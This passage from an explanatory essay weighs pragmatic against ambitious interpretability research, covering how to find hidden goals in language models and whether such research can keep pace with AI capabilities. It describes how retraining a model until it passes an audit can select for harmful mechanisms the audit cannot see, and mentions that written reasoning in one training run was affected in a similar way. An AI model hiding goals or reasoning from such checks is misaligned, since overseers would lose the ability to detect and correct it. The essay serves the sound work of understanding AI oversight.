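Whether researchers should aim for a full explanation depends on what they want to show. Finding one mechanism that makes a model pursue a hidden goal can be enough to prove that the goal exists, but proving that a model has no hidden goal requires ruling out such mechanisms everywhere in it, including in the parts nobody has explained. The pragmatic approach is much better suited to finding hidden goals than to ruling them out, and finding them could by itself prevent a lot of harm.

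Partial methods may also become less effective when developers rely on them. Suppose an audit can detect a harmful mechanism in 90% of the places where one might form. If mechanisms form in random places, the audit will miss one in ten. But if developers keep retraining the model until it passes, they will tend to select for mechanisms in places the audit can't check, and it could miss nearly all of them. Something similar happened to the written reasoning in Google's small training run.

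Another commenter on Gao's post defended the ambitious approach, arguing that someone who understands why a model misbehaves can correct the cause directly, instead of training until a warning signal disappears. A deeper explanation may also leave fewer places in the model where the behaviour could go undetected. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in a large model. DeepMind would reply that a full explanation can't protect anyone until researchers have produced one.

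### Can the research keep pace?

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he bet that an MRI for AI would be ready by some point between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, the MRI could arrive three to nine years after the systems it was supposed to check. He suggested using export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to work on interpretability, but even two years wouldn't close a three-year gap.

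The delay is less serious if findings carry over from one model to the next, and some do. Arora and colleagues found the same steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Llama that Anthropic had found in Claude, and induction heads appear in many transformers. But a new design could make some of this knowledge obsolete, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly already reuses its layers in a way that most earlier models didn't.

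Gao and DeepMind's team draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Gao thinks deep principles are the knowledge most likely to remain useful if model designs change. DeepMind's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models if they arrive soon, and would rather keep studying the newest models. The commenter who defended the ambitious approach judged it by what it might achieve with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour, whereas Anthropic's team now chooses much of its work by what could help within 18 months.
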